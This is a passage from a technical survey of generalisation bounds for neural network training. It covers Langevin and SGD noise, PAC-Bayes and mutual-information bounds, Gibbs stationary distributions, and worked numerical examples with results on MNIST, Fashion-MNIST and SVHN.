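A convenient prior is the distribution of a second run that has the same starting point and the same amount of noise, but replaces gₜ with a prediction ĝₜ that does not use the data on which the bound is computed. At each step, the two Gaussians have equal variances and their centres differ by η(gₜ − ĝₜ), so the one-step divergence is (βη/4)‖gₜ − ĝₜ‖².

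The chain rule adds these up. The density of a whole trajectory is the product of the densities of each iterate given the earlier ones, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such densities is a sum over steps. Averaging over Q gives

KL(final weights) ≤ KL(trajectory) = sum over t of the average of (βη/4)‖gₜ − ĝₜ‖²

The inequality holds because discarding the earlier iterates cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

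With η = 0.01 and β = 10,000, the factor βη/4 is 25. If the prior predicts a zero gradient at every step and the first gradient has length 2, the first step adds 25 × 4 = 100 nats. The second gradient depends on the noise in the first step, so the chain rule averages its squared length over that noise. If the average is 1, the second step adds 25 nats, for a total of 125. If 10,000 steps add 62.5 nats each on average, the total is 625,000 nats, and with n = 60,000 the allowed gap is 2.28.

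More noise lowers the sum but interferes with training. The number of weights determines the length of the noise vector, although it does not appear in the sum. With a million weights, the noise in this example moves the network by about 1.4 at each step, while the first gradient moves it by only 0.02. If the analyst instead makes the noise as long as the gradient move, and the prior predicts a zero gradient, each step adds d/2 nats to the sum, or 500,000 for a million weights.

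Mou and colleagues prove two bounds for Langevin training. Their PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability over training sets and contains √((β/n) Σηₜ‖gₜ‖²). Their stability bound holds only on average but shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. It contains L√(β Σηₜ), where L is an upper bound on how much the gradients of two examples can differ. The 1/n rate requires a learning rate ηₜ below 1/(βL²), and each step taken before ηₜ falls that low adds an amount of order 1/n to the bound. If ηₜ never falls that low, the bound can therefore become vacuous after about one pass over the data.

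### Predicting gradients from part of the data

Zero is a poor prediction of the gradient. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) instead predict each gradient from a random subset of k training examples and compute the bound on the other n − k. The prior may depend on the subset because the remaining examples are independent of it. The prior uses the same batches as the real run, with the actual gradients for batch examples in the subset and the subset's average gradient for the others.

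The prediction error eₜ is then the fraction of the batch outside the subset, times the difference between the average gradient of those outside examples and the average gradient of the subset. Negrea and colleagues call this error the incoherence of the gradients. In their experiments on several datasets and architectures, ‖eₜ‖² was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 625,000 nats in the example to 6,250. With half the data used for the prior, the standard theorem would allow a gap of 0.32 instead of 2.28.

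Negrea and colleagues found it best to leave out a single example. The prediction is then exact unless the batch contains that example, which happens about once in 600 steps with n = 60,000 and B = 100. If the example's gradient differs from the average by a vector of length 2, the error is 2/100 = 0.02, and the step adds 25 × 0.02² = 0.01 nats to the KL. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.07 after one pass, 0.22 after ten and 0.71 after a hundred.

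This version bounds only the gap averaged over training sets, noise and the choice of omitted example. In simulations by Negrea and colleagues, their bound stayed non-vacuous for many more passes than the earlier bound by Mou and colleagues. Their bound was tightest at low learning rates and low β, but they note that these settings make it hard to reach a very low training error.

### Rounding the unpredicted part of each update

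Luo, Bei and Li (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, avoid Gaussian noise by making the updates discrete. They too choose a random subset of k examples before training. Each update follows the subset's exact gradient plus a correction. To get the correction, the algorithm takes the difference between the full gradient and the subset's, and rounds it towards zero, weight by weight, to a multiple of a grid spacing c. When c is close to zero, the algorithm is nearly ordinary gradient descent. A version for SGD does the same within each batch.

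The prior runs the same algorithm on the subset alone and replaces the rounded correction by c times a random vector of whole numbers. It gives a vector a a probability proportional to p^(‖a‖²), so zero corrections are by far the most likely. The real run without batches is deterministic, so its divergence at each step is just the logarithm of one over the probability of the correction that occurred. Luo and colleagues bound this by 3dp + ln(1/p)‖aₜ‖². Setting p = 1/(dT) and adding up the steps gives

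KL ≤ 3 + ln(dT) × (sum over t of ‖aₜ‖²)

Rounding never increases a correction, so ‖aₜ‖² is at most (η/c)² times the squared gradient difference. The bound holds with high probability over the data and the choice of subset, including when training uses momentum. It depends on the number of weights only through a logarithm and the gradient difference, but the penalty grows as 1/c² as the grid becomes finer.

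Luo and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.4 million weights on MNIST and obtained an error bound of 0.026, against a test error of 0.011. For a network with 18 million weights on CIFAR-10, the bound was 0.198 and the test error 0.18. These bounds are tight, but Luo and colleagues point out a possible problem. If the algorithm learns mostly from the subset, the error on the other examples amounts to a validation error, and the bound does little to explain how SGD generalises from the data it fits.

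The MNIST result suggests that the subset provided almost all of the training signal. With 30,000 images outside the subset, a bound of 0.026 allows at most about 600 nats. Moving one weight by one grid unit uses ln(dT), or 21 nats, so those images can have caused at most 28 such moves in 990 steps. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation allows about 270 moves in 8,000 steps. Luo and colleagues reply that the error on the images outside the subset was close to the error on the whole training set and well below the test error. This does not explain how the network could learn so much about the 40,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the subset from so few moves.

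The bounds also differed between datasets with different proportions of random labels. Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of ordinary gradient descent and SGD, without the subset and the rounding, as an open problem.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) adds noise only in the analysis, so training stays unchanged, and bounds the average gap through mutual information. The mutual information I between the training set and the final weights is the average of KL(Q‖P) over training sets when P is the mean of Q over all possible training sets. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)). *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) notes that I can be infinite for SGD itself.

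Neu and colleagues therefore define a second, imaginary trajectory:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − ηgₜ + Gaussian noise with variance τ² per weight

The gradient gₜ comes from the real iterate wₜ, so the imaginary trajectory is the real one plus accumulated noise. Its final weights have finite mutual information with the data, and the chain rule bounds this by a sum over steps. The result has two parts:

average gap ≤ trajectory term + flatness term

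The trajectory term is the square root of a sum, over training steps, of η²/(nτ²) times two quantities. The first is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient (the gradient of the expected loss on new data). The second measures how much the population gradient changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. The flatness term compares how much the noise changes the loss on new data with how much it changes the loss on the training data. It has the same form as the extra term that Lemire Paquin and colleagues identified for the network at the centre of Q.

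A larger τ lowers the trajectory term and usually raises the flatness term. The analyst can choose the best τ without a penalty, because the noise does not affect training and the bound is an average over training sets. However, τ cannot depend on the iterates of a particular run. The noise can also differ between directions, and *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* recommends large noise in flat directions and small noise in sharp ones.

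To see how the settings enter, suppose that the loss has curvature at most M, that single-example gradients have variance at most v around the population gradient, and that SGD makes one pass. Ignoring the gradient-sensitivity part of the trajectory term, the formula of Neu and colleagues then has the form a/τ + bτ², with a proportional to η√(Tv/(Bn)) and b to MdT. Choosing the best τ makes the bound proportional to

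(ηT)^(2/3) × (vMd/(Bn))^(1/3)

If T is proportional to n and the batch size is fixed, the bound does not shrink with n at the classic learning rate of order 1/√n. At a learning rate of order 1/n, it shrinks as n^(−1/3). A single pass takes n/B steps, so doubling the batch size at the same learning rate halves the bound, until the ignored part of the bound dominates. Neu and colleagues point out that larger batches often give worse test error in practice, contrary to this result, and that their analysis does not explain why SGD moves towards solutions that generalise well.

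*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) explains that, when SGD makes several passes over the data, the distance between batch and population gradients includes both sampling noise and any bias of the training gradients relative to the population gradient. This bias helps with the random-label control, because once a network has memorised random labels, its training gradients are close to zero but its population gradient is not, so the trajectory term keeps growing. But the population gradient is unknown and the bound contains averages over training sets, so a single run does not provide the bound's exact value.

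### Following the density of the initial weights

*Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) shows that the randomness of the initial weights is enough to obtain a PAC-Bayesian bound. The prior is the density ρ₀ of the initial weights, and the posterior is the density of the final weights when the same training procedure starts from weights drawn from ρ₀.

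A gradient step moves each point w to w − η∇C(w), where C is the training loss on the current batch. If η is at most 1/(2M), where M is again the largest curvature, no two points land in the same place. The step then changes a small volume around w by a factor det(I − ηH), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of C at w. Where volume shrinks, density rises by the inverse factor. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-ratio of posterior to prior density at the final weights:

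ln(ρ₀(w₀)/ρ₀(w_T)) + sum over steps t and directions i of ln(1/(1 − ηλₜᵢ))

The λₜᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures in its principal directions. This log-ratio replaces the KL divergence in the relative-entropy bound. The result holds with high probability over the training set, the initial weights and the batches, and it applies to the network that training produced rather than to an average over networks.

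For Gaussian initial weights with variance σ², the first term is (‖w_T‖² − ‖w₀‖²)/(2σ²). In the second term, a direction with ηλ = 0.1 adds 0.105 nats per step, or about 1,050 nats over 10,000 steps. If ten directions have this curvature throughout training and the rest are flat, the total is about 10,500 nats. Without the first term, the error limit at zero training error and n = 60,000 is then 0.16, and it rises to 0.83 with a hundred such directions. Clerico and colleagues cite experiments in which only a few directions had large curvature late in training, but in the worst case the amount added at each step is proportional to d.

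The bound's complexity term keeps growing after training has stopped making progress. On a quadratic loss with ηλ = 0.1, the distance to the minimum falls to less than a thirty-thousandth of its initial value in 100 steps. In a 10,000-step run, about 99% of the growth in the complexity term from that direction comes after those 100 steps. Clerico and colleagues note that in the continuous-time version the bound grows without limit as T increases, because the density concentrates at the minima. The learning-rate condition is also restrictive, since gradient descent on a quadratic loss converges for any η below 2/M, which is four times the theorem's limit.

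Clerico and colleagues show that the first term grows at most in proportion to width for very wide networks trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared loss, with learning rates that shrink as 1/width. This improves on counting weights, since the number of weights grows as the square of the width, but it is weaker than Cao and Gu's bound, which does not grow with width.

With momentum, the density is over both the weights w and the previous move v, and the initial v must be random too. For μ > 0 a momentum step is always reversible, since wₜ₊₁ − vₜ₊₁ gives wₜ and the update rule then gives vₜ. Every step shrinks volume by a factor of μ^d whatever the loss, so the sum over curvatures becomes dT·ln(1/μ). For a million weights and 1,000 steps, this term is 105 million nats at μ = 0.9 and 10 million at μ = 0.99. It grows without limit as μ approaches zero, even though the corresponding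 term for plain SGD is finite. The momentum term therefore reflects how quickly the influence of the previous move decays, which may be unrelated to test error. Clerico and colleagues report no experiments for any version of their bound.

### How the sums grow with training

The table shows how the main term of each step-by-step bound changes with the training settings. It assumes that gradients, curvatures and noise levels stay the same, and it uses the simplified formula above for noise in the proof. The last row is for small ηλ and no momentum. Doubling the width roughly quadruples d.

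| Source of finite KL or mutual information | T doubles | η doubles | η doubles and T halves | d quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin noise | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rounded corrections | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1.07 |
| Noise in the proof only | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | unchanged | × 1.6 |
| Random initialisation | × 2 | × 2 | unchanged | × 1 to × 4 |

All four grow with T, so they become looser if training continues after the test error has levelled off. In three of them, η and T enter only through their product. So if a run with a higher learning rate and proportionally fewer steps has a lower bound, it must have encountered smaller gradients, less gradient variance or flatter regions, which the formulas do not predict.

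Mou and colleagues consider it useful for a bound to grow with the number of steps T, because SGD needs many more steps to fit random labels than true ones. Such a bound can therefore be larger for random labels even when the architecture and the final training error are the same. But a slow run on true labels would also raise the bound.

The mutual-information bounds are also limited because they apply only to the gap averaged over training sets. An average gap of at most 0.05 is compatible with a gap of 0.5 on one training set in ten and none on the others. London notes that a high-probability bound always implies a bound on the average, with δ added for a loss between 0 and 1. The reverse does not hold, so the results of Negrea and colleagues and of Neu and colleagues do not bound the gap for a particular trained network.

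In at least one case, the bound does not keep growing with T. Mou and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, with λ = 1/(βσ₀²), where σ₀² is the variance of the initial weights. The penalty makes the contributions of early steps to the KL divergence decay exponentially. For continuous-time Langevin training with gradients of norm at most L, the main term levels off at about Lβσ₀/(2√n), up to a constant. With β = 10,000, σ₀ = 0.05, L = 1 and n = 60,000, this is about 1.0, which is still vacuous. Lowering β would reduce the term in proportion but add noise to the training.

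## Bounds from the long-run distribution of noisy training

The step-by-step sums grow with T because every step adds to them, even if later noise erases its effect on the weights. If the settings of noisy training stay fixed, the weights may settle into a stationary distribution, and a bound built on that distribution need not depend on the path or the number of steps. For SGD, a formula for this distribution exists only in a simplified model, but Langevin training has an explicit one for a wide range of losses. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the Langevin formula to bound the generalisation gap at every moment of the run, including long before the weights settle.

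### SGD near a minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, modelled SGD with a constant learning rate near a minimum, where the gradient pulls the weights towards the minimum and batch noise keeps pushing them away. The model assumes that the noise in the batch gradient is Gaussian with covariance V/B, where V is the covariance of single-example gradients and is constant in this region. It also assumes that the steps are small enough to be approximated by a continuous-time equation, and that the loss in this region is quadratic with a positive definite Hessian H.

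Under these assumptions the stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred at the minimum, and its covariance Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)V

In a single direction with curvature h and gradient variance v, each step adds noise with variance η²v/B, and the gradient removes a fraction 2ηh of the existing variance. The equation sets these two effects equal, which gives a variance of ηv/(2hB). With η = 0.1, B = 100 and h = v = 1, this is 0.0005, so the weight typically lies about 0.022 from the minimum. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the variance unchanged, because only the noise ratio η/B matters. Momentum replaces η/B with η/((1 − μ)B), which widens the distribution without changing its shape. Setting μ = 0.9 widens it as much as a tenfold increase in the learning rate.

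Mandt and colleagues compared the prediction with SGD iterates from a linear regression on wine-quality data and found a close match. They point out that the assumptions often fail while SGD is still moving towards a minimum. The small-step assumption also fails at high learning rates. With finite steps on a quadratic loss, the variance is ηv/(hB(2 − ηh)), which is 5% above the model's value at ηh = 0.1 and twice that value at ηh = 1.

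If Q were this Gaussian, raising η/B would usually lower its KL divergence from a broad prior. When Q is much narrower than the prior, doubling its variance reduces the divergence by about 0.35 nats per direction, or 350,000 nats for a million weights. The noise raises the training loss only slightly, by η/(4B) times the total gradient variance, which is 0.001 if η/B = 0.001 and the total variance is 4. However, the KL divergence also depends on how far the minimum lies from the initial weights, which the model does not predict.

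If a network has more weights than training examples, V lacks full rank because it comes from only n gradients. Once their mean is subtracted, these span at most n − 1 directions, so with a million weights and n = 60,000, at least 940,001 directions receive no noise. Mandt and colleagues state that Σ then lacks full rank too, which would make the KL divergence from a continuous prior infinite. But unequal curvatures can spread the noise into more directions. For example, if two axes have curvatures 1 and 2 and the noise acts only along the diagonal between them, it spreads over both dimensions. Directions that the noise still cannot reach have no spread. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a very small amount of equal noise in every direction.

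### The Gibbs distribution

Langevin training adds this kind of noise, though usually much more of it. In the quadratic model with full-batch gradients, the right-hand side of the covariance equation becomes 2/β times the identity matrix, and the solution is Σ = H⁻¹/β. The resulting Gaussian distribution of the weights has density proportional to exp(−βL(w)), where L is the training loss. The same exponential form holds for non-quadratic losses, provided something stops the weights from drifting away without limit.

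Suppose that the initial weights have a Gaussian distribution p₀ with mean zero and variance σ₀², and that training adds the penalty ‖w‖²/(2βσ₀²) to the loss, as Mou and colleagues did. In continuous time, the stationary distribution is then

p∞(w) = p₀(w)·exp(−βL(w))/Z

This is a Gibbs distribution, of the same form as the Gibbs posterior in Catoni's bound, with β in place of λ and the training loss in place of the training error. The partition function Z is the average of exp(−βL) over p₀. It makes the total probability 1, but is usually infeasible to compute for a neural network. At β = 0 the Gibbs distribution equals p₀, and as β grows it concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss.

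A network drawn from a Gibbs distribution generalises well if β is small compared with n. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) proves that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap of a single draw is at most β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the fact that replacing one training example changes βL(w) by at most β/n. With n = 60,000, β = 1,800 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.035.

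Maurer's bound applies to training only if the run has reached the Gibbs distribution, which may take far too long. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) explains that convergence proofs typically rely on a constant that worsens exponentially as β increases.

### Why the KL divergence stays bounded

Harel and colleagues do not need the distribution of the weights to converge to the long-run distribution p∞. For a fixed training set, let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t over the random initial weights and the noise. Their argument starts from the fact that KL(p_t‖p∞) never increases with t.

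The KL divergence between the distribution of the weights at step t, p_t, and the stationary distribution, p∞, never increases during training. The proof compares two runs of the same training process, one with current weights drawn from p_t and the other with current weights drawn from p∞. Each run gives a pair, made up of the current weights and the weights one step later. Both runs follow the same update rule, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is KL(p_t‖p∞). Discarding the earlier weights cannot increase this divergence. The later weights have distribution p_{t+1} in the first run and p∞ in the second, because p∞ is stationary, so KL(p_{t+1}‖p∞) ≤ KL(p_t‖p∞). Harel and colleagues credit the information theorist Thomas Cover with this generalised second law of thermodynamics. When the stationary distribution is uniform, it reduces to the statement that entropy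 never falls.

A PAC-Bayes bound needs the divergence from a prior, and p∞ cannot be the prior because it depends on the training data. The initial distribution p₀ can. Write E₀ and E_t for averages over p₀ and p_t. Since ln(p∞/p₀) = −βL − ln Z,

KL(p_t‖p₀) = KL(p_t‖p∞) − βE_t[L] − ln Z

KL(p₀‖p∞) = βE₀[L] + ln Z

The divergence KL(p_t‖p∞) in the upper line is at most KL(p₀‖p∞), because it never rises. Substituting the lower line brings in +ln Z, which cancels the −ln Z already there:

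KL(p_t‖p₀) ≤ β(E₀[L] − E_t[L]) ≤ βE₀[L]

The KL divergence is therefore at most β times the fall in average training loss. With the square-root bound, this gives for any time t, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

average gap at time t ≤ √[(βE₀[L] + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

The generalisation gap can be measured in error rate even though training minimises cross-entropy. The proof needs a small repair, because Harel and colleagues obtain the term ln(1/δ) by choosing the best λ in Catoni's bound, and this λ depends slightly on the training set through E₀[L]. Tsipory and colleagues later state the bound with ln(n/δ) instead, which follows from Maurer's 2004 theorem and barely changes the bound's value.

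The number of weights does not appear in the bound because the penalty matches the initial distribution. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the noise spreads it out and the penalty pulls it back, and the two balance at variance σ₀², the weight's initial variance. Its distribution never changes, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. The average initial loss also stays about the same as width grows, because standard initialisation keeps the size of a wide network's outputs roughly constant.

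In the earlier Langevin example with β = 10,000, the sum over 10,000 steps was 625,000 nats and the allowed gap was 2.28. For ten balanced classes and an initial loss of ln 10, the new argument limits the KL divergence to about 23,000 nats and the gap to 0.44, for any number of steps. Other bounds that stay finite as training continues can be far looser. Harel and colleagues cite one by Li, Luo and Qiao that contains the factor exp(4βC), where C bounds the loss.

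The bound applies to an average over repeated runs on the same training set. Harel and colleagues also prove a version for a single run, but it replaces E₀[L] with the largest possible loss at initialisation. This maximum is usually infinite for cross-entropy with Gaussian initial weights. It is finite if the weights are initialised uniformly in a box and training keeps them there, but it may then grow with d.

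### How much noise prevents memorisation

An untrained network that gives K classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln K, so the KL divergence is at most β ln K. Memorising n random labels requires a KL divergence of at least about n ln K nats. Langevin training therefore cannot memorise them unless β is at least about n, regardless of network width or training time.

With two classes and β = 0.03n, the bound on the gap is 0.10. The error on new random labels is 0.5, so the average training error must stay above about 0.40. The bound therefore passes the random-label control, but it limits the gap equally for true and random labels, so only the training error can distinguish them. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) sharpens the bound by also using training errors at smaller values of β.

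The bound is useful only if training still fits true labels when β is below n. Harel and colleagues analyse linear regression with more examples than weights. After the weights settle, the noise adds about d/(2β) to the average training loss, or 0.05 when d = 600 and β = 6,000. It adds a similar amount to the loss on new data when d is much smaller than n. β therefore needs to be much larger than d to limit the harm from noise, but much smaller than n to keep the gap small. Networks with more weights than examples cannot meet both conditions if d includes every weight, although only directions that affect the loss should count towards d.

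Tsipory and colleagues prove that noisy training of very wide networks can reach a low training loss, assuming squared loss and smooth activation functions. The average loss falls exponentially to a floor, which under standard parameterisation is of order n/β with one hidden layer and n²/β with more. The width must be at least of order βn, up to logarithmic factors. A low floor therefore requires so little noise that β is well above n, and the generalisation bound is then vacuous.

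Better constants would not close this gap for arbitrary labels. If a theorem guaranteed low training error with β far below n, the bound of Harel and colleagues would imply low error on new random labels, which is impossible. Tsipory and colleagues conclude that any such theorem must restrict the labels.

### Results on three image datasets

Harel and colleagues trained networks with Langevin noise on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They split the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers and about 365,000 weights, and trained it for 60 passes through the training data with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the MNIST results. The bound on the gap holds with 99% probability, and the error limit is the training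 error plus that bound.

| β | Training error | Test error | Bound on gap | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| 0.15n | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| 0.4n | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| 0.7n | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.525 |
| n | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| 2n | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| No noise | 0.000 | 0.023 | above 1 | above 1 |

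The bound on test error is informative up to β = 0.4n, but across the seven noise levels it falls as the test error rises, and it is tightest where the test error is highest. Choosing the noise level with the lowest bound would give five times the test error of training without noise.

The other two datasets show much the same pattern. For SVHN, Harel and colleagues used a convolutional network and 80 passes.

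| β | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST error limit | SVHN test error | SVHN error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01n | – | – | 0.103 | 0.134 |
| 0.03n | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| 0.15n | 0.080 | 0.338 | 0.045 | 0.253 |
| 0.4n | 0.072 | 0.490 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| 0.7n | 0.069 | 0.621 | 0.036 | 0.507 |
| n | 0.068 | 0.727 | 0.034 | 0.601 |
| 2n | 0.067 | 0.997 | 0.037 | 0.841 |
| No noise | 0.068 | above 1 | – | – |

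On SVHN the lowest bound, 0.134, is only 0.03 above the test error, but that network makes three times as many errors as the best one. On Fashion-MNIST, moderate noise (β = n) left the test error unchanged and narrowed the gap between training and test error from 0.043 to 0.015, because the training error doubled. Harel and colleagues state that their theory does not predict that more noise will improve test error. They see a benefit in tasks that a network cannot learn, where noise keeps the training error high and so prevents a low training error from being mistaken for success.

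The bound also follows the measured gap only loosely. When β is at least 0.4n on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound is roughly 40 to 60 times the gap. On SVHN, the measured gap fell from 0.029 to 0.019 as β rose from 0.01n to 0.4n, while the bound grew sixfold.

Part of the looseness comes from the square-root form. With the relative-entropy form, the MNIST error limits at β = 0.03n, 0.4n and n would be about 0.18, 0.33 and 0.56 instead of 0.21, 0.41 and 0.62. The limit at β = n would still be vacuous, and the order would not change.

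Harel and colleagues also tested a synthetic task in which the label is the parity of three of 70 binary inputs. Networks overfitted when β was n² or more, and generalised better when β was between 1.5n and 12n. Harel and colleagues report informative bounds in several cases. With an initial loss of ln 2, however, the bound on the gap is 0.72 at β = 1.5n, so those cases must have had more noise than the runs with β between 1.5n and 12n.

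The bound on the gap depends only on β, n, δ and the initial loss, so it can be calculated before training. The guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments, though. The theorem assumes continuous time and a loss with two continuous derivatives, but training used finite steps and the networks had ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

### What separates Langevin training from SGD

SGD's own noise is usually much weaker than the bound requires. In the quadratic model, batch noise with variance v in some direction has the same effect as Langevin noise with β = 2B/(ηv). Suppose η = 0.01, B = 100 and the total gradient variance is 4, spread evenly over a million weights. Then v is 0.000004 and β is 5 billion, far above n = 60,000. If the same variance were spread evenly over only 100 directions, β would be 500,000 in those directions and infinite in the rest. Harel and colleagues defend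 the required noise level for Langevin training, arguing that β of order n is common when Langevin methods sample from a Bayesian posterior and that earlier bounds for Langevin training needed at least as much noise. Their argument does not extend the bound to ordinary SGD.

Tsipory and colleagues note that the same Gibbs distribution remains stationary when noise differs between directions, provided that a fixed matrix sets the noise covariance and also multiplies the gradient, so that steps are proportionally larger in directions with more noise. SGD does not rescale its gradient in this way. Its noise also changes as the weights move, and Harel and colleagues acknowledge that this noise may have low rank, in which case the weights could concentrate on a thin surface and the KL divergence could be infinite.

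These bounds do cover noise that is equal in all directions but varies in strength with the loss. If the noise variance is proportional to L + α and the weights stay in a box, (β + 1)ln(1 + L/α) replaces βL. With α = 0.1 and an initial loss of 0.7, the KL divergence is then at most about 2.1β. Near zero loss, the noise is as weak as in ordinary Langevin training with ten times the β, where the bound would be 7β. Noise that weakens as the network fits the data can therefore give a better trade-off between fit and KL divergence than constant noise.

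The general theorem applies to any training process that follows the same random rule at every step, including SGD with a constant learning rate and fresh random batches. It requires a stationary distribution with a known density relative to the prior. But even an exact formula for SGD's stationary density might not help. If the prior has standard deviation σ and the stationary distribution is, in the most favourable case, a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation σ/10, the theorem allows a KL divergence of 49.5 nats per weight, or 49.5 million nats for a million weights. The stationary distribution's KL divergence from the prior is 1.8 nats per weight, but the theorem's figure is much larger because it also has to cover every intermediate time.

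Harel and colleagues show that this extra term cannot simply be dropped. They construct a process that starts independently of the data and whose stationary distribution has a KL divergence of only ln 2 from its initial distribution. After one step, the generalisation gap of its predictor does not shrink as n grows. The KL divergence of the initial distribution from the stationary one is infinite.

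Langevin training with finite steps also does not sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution. For a quadratic loss, in a direction with curvature h, its variance is twice that of the Gibbs distribution when ηh = 1, and it has no stationary distribution when ηh is above 2. *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) bounds the KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution after a given number of steps. Part of the bound decays as training continues, but the rest is proportional to both the step size and d. According to Harel and colleagues, error terms of this kind usually make the resulting generalisation bound vacuous. They suggest an accept-or-reject test after each step, which restores the exact Gibbs distribution but changes the algorithm. *Generalization of Noisy SGD in Unbounded Non-Convex Settings* instead compares two finite-step Langevin runs on different datasets, and obtains bounds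 that do not grow with the number of steps, under a condition on the tails of the loss.

The penalty has to match the initial distribution. If it is a quarter of the required strength, the KL divergence grows by 0.32 nats per weight, which makes the bound vacuous for a network with a million weights. If only one layer has a mismatched penalty, only that layer's weights add to the bound. With no penalty or box, the stationary distribution may not exist, and Harel and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive network would probably fit random labels eventually.

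They argue that the penalty alone does not explain generalisation, because it is small and networks under comparable restrictions can still fit arbitrary labels. In their experiments, it had no significant effect over practical training times. However, the penalty is stronger at smaller β, where the bound is also tighter. For initial variance 1/256 and n = 60,000, it adds 0.0043 times each weight to the gradient at β = n, but 0.14 times each weight at β = 0.03n. With a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty alone would shrink the weights over 1,000 steps by 4% at β = n and by 76% at β = 0.03n.

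### Bounds for SGD without its stationary distribution

Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, object that the stationary distribution may not exist in many applications, and its density may be intractable if it does. They therefore take the prior π to be the stationary distribution of a different process, which does not depend on the training data and which the analyst can choose.

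Their method tracks how fast the KL divergence from π changes, an approach known as entropy flow. Earlier versions needed Gaussian noise or another specific type. To cover any Markov algorithm, including SGD with a constant learning rate, Dupuis and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps by a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean t. For t = 10,000, the run usually stops between steps 9,800 and 10,200. The rate of change is then

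d/dt KL = Δ(t) − E(t)

Here Δ(t) measures how much a step of the actual algorithm differs from a step of the data-independent process, and E(t) reflects how strongly the latter pulls any distribution back towards π. If this pull removes at least a fraction γ of the KL divergence per unit of time, the divergence that builds up by time T is at most

integral from 0 to T of exp(−γ(T − t))·Δ(t) dt

plus whatever remains of the initial divergence. The influence of early steps fades, as it did in the bound by Mou and colleagues with a penalty. If Δ stays at 0.5 and γ is 0.001, the integral levels off at 500 nats. Without the pull, it would reach 5,000 nats by time 10,000 and keep growing.

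The bound applies to an average over nearby iterates, not to the network after exactly T steps. Its size depends on the comparison process, which cannot use the training data. A process that returns quickly to π makes γ large, but Δ is small only if the process's steps resemble those of SGD on the training data.

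## Bounds computed for trained networks on small image datasets

The informative bounds so far have come from altered training. Luo and colleagues rounded the updates, and Harel and colleagues added Langevin noise. Another approach leaves SGD unchanged and adds noise afterwards, by building a posterior Q around the weights that SGD found. The resulting bound applies to the noisy network, whose error can differ considerably from that of the SGD network.

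### Retraining a Gaussian around the SGD solution

Dziugaite and Roy divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images for 20 passes, using SGD with learning rate η = 0.01, momentum μ = 0.9 and batch size B = 100. They then centred a Gaussian Q on the SGD weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and adjusted the centre and variances to minimise the square-root bound, using a smooth loss in place of the error rate. Each of the 200,000 optimisation steps drew one noisy network from Q and used the gradient of its loss plus the KL term to update Q.

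The prior is a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights. Its variance is chosen from the grid 0.1·exp(−j/100), where j is a whole number, and the choice may depend on the training data. A union bound accounts for this choice by assigning each j a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. This adds a penalty of about 12 nats near exp(−6), the variance at which the optimisation started. The final bound uses the relative-entropy form and 150,000 networks sampled from Q, and it holds with probability 0.965.

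| Hidden layers | Weights | SGD training error | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
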